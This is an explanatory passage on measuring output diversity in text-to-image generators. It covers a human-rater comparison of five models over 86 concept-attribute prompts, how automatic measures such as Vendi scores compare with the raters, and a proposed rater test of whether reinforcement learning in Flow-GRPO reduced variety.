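The main study used 86 concept and attribute pairs, such as apples and color or chairs and style. A language model proposed the pairs, and the researchers checked them by hand. They compared five released generators: Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. Every generator made 20 images for each prompt, and the researchers drew ten random sets of eight from those images. Five raters judged each side-by-side comparison, counting before they answered.

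By this design, comparing one pair of generators takes

$$86 \times 10 \times 5 = 4{,}300$$

ratings. At the average of 32 seconds each, that is about 38 hours of work. All ten pairs would take 43,000 ratings, though the paper reports a total of 24,591, including the pilot runs, and does not explain the difference.

To compare two generators, the researchers took the most common answer among the five raters, combined the ten comparisons for each concept into one result, and counted how many concepts each generator won. They then used a two-sided binomial test to check whether the wins were consistent with an even split. Without ties, a generator would have to win at least 53 of the 86 concepts for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

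The conclusions were the same with 74 concepts, but differences such as the one between Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 went undetected with much smaller sets of prompts. A study with 20 prompts could therefore easily find no significant loss of variety even if variety had fallen.

Raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, as no other model was significantly more varied than either. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more varied than any other model.

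The binomial test reflects how consistently one generator wins, but not how large the difference is. The raters' counts could show that. For example, a fall from an average of five colors to three in a set of eight images would be easier to understand than a fall in DINO distance from 0.21 to 0.16.

### Automatic measures against the raters

Vendi scores agreed with people's choices about 80% of the time in the roughly one-quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts differed by more than four, and 65% of the time overall. Both figures exclude pairs that raters considered equally diverse.

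Those equal pairs matter for claims that training has preserved variety. The researchers tested whether small differences in Vendi score identified them, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Every encoder scored below 0.6, so similar Vendi scores for two sets of eight images are very weak evidence that people would find the sets equally varied. Averages over hundreds of prompts are steadier, but they do not help if the encoder does not capture the attribute that has changed.

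The researchers also tried to direct some encoders to the right attribute by giving them a relevant question with the image, such as one about the object's color. These questions did not consistently work better than an unrelated one about where the Eiffel Tower is, which suggests that the text had little effect on the encoders' output.

The multimodal language model Gemini 2.5 Flash was more promising. It received the same kind of instructions as the raters, including the request to count, and was more accurate than they were on the test sets with known answers. Such a model could judge every checkpoint of a long run at little cost, but it would first need to be compared with people on images from trained generators, where the differences are subtler than between roses of eight colors.

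### Using the protocol on a trained flow model

The Google DeepMind study compared different released generators, not the same generator before and after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' diversity study comes closer to testing a reinforcement-learned flow model attribute by attribute, since each set concerns identity, style, layout or tone. However, evaluators picked one winner from five methods without counting anything, and the question also covered prompt following. Tan and colleagues cite the Google DeepMind paper to explain why variety matters, but their main evidence comes from feature encoders.

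A direct test of the claim in *Flow-GRPO* would compare SD3.5-M with the released PickScore model on the 86 prompts. Raters would need to see the images unlabeled and be able to call two sets equal. The test would take about 38 hours of rating, which is modest compared with the resources needed for training, but repeating it at five checkpoints would take about 190 hours.

The prompts would also need to include people. The researchers told the language model that proposed the prompts to leave people out, yet near-identical faces are among the clearest signs of collapse in these generators. For portraits, raters could count different poses, hairstyles or backgrounds. Counting different faces may be harder, because people can disagree about whether two similar faces belong to the same person.

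Sets of images for a single concept would still not show whether images for different prompts have become more alike. To test for that, each set could contain one image for each of eight unrelated prompts that don't specify a style, and raters could count the distinct color palettes or kinds of lighting.
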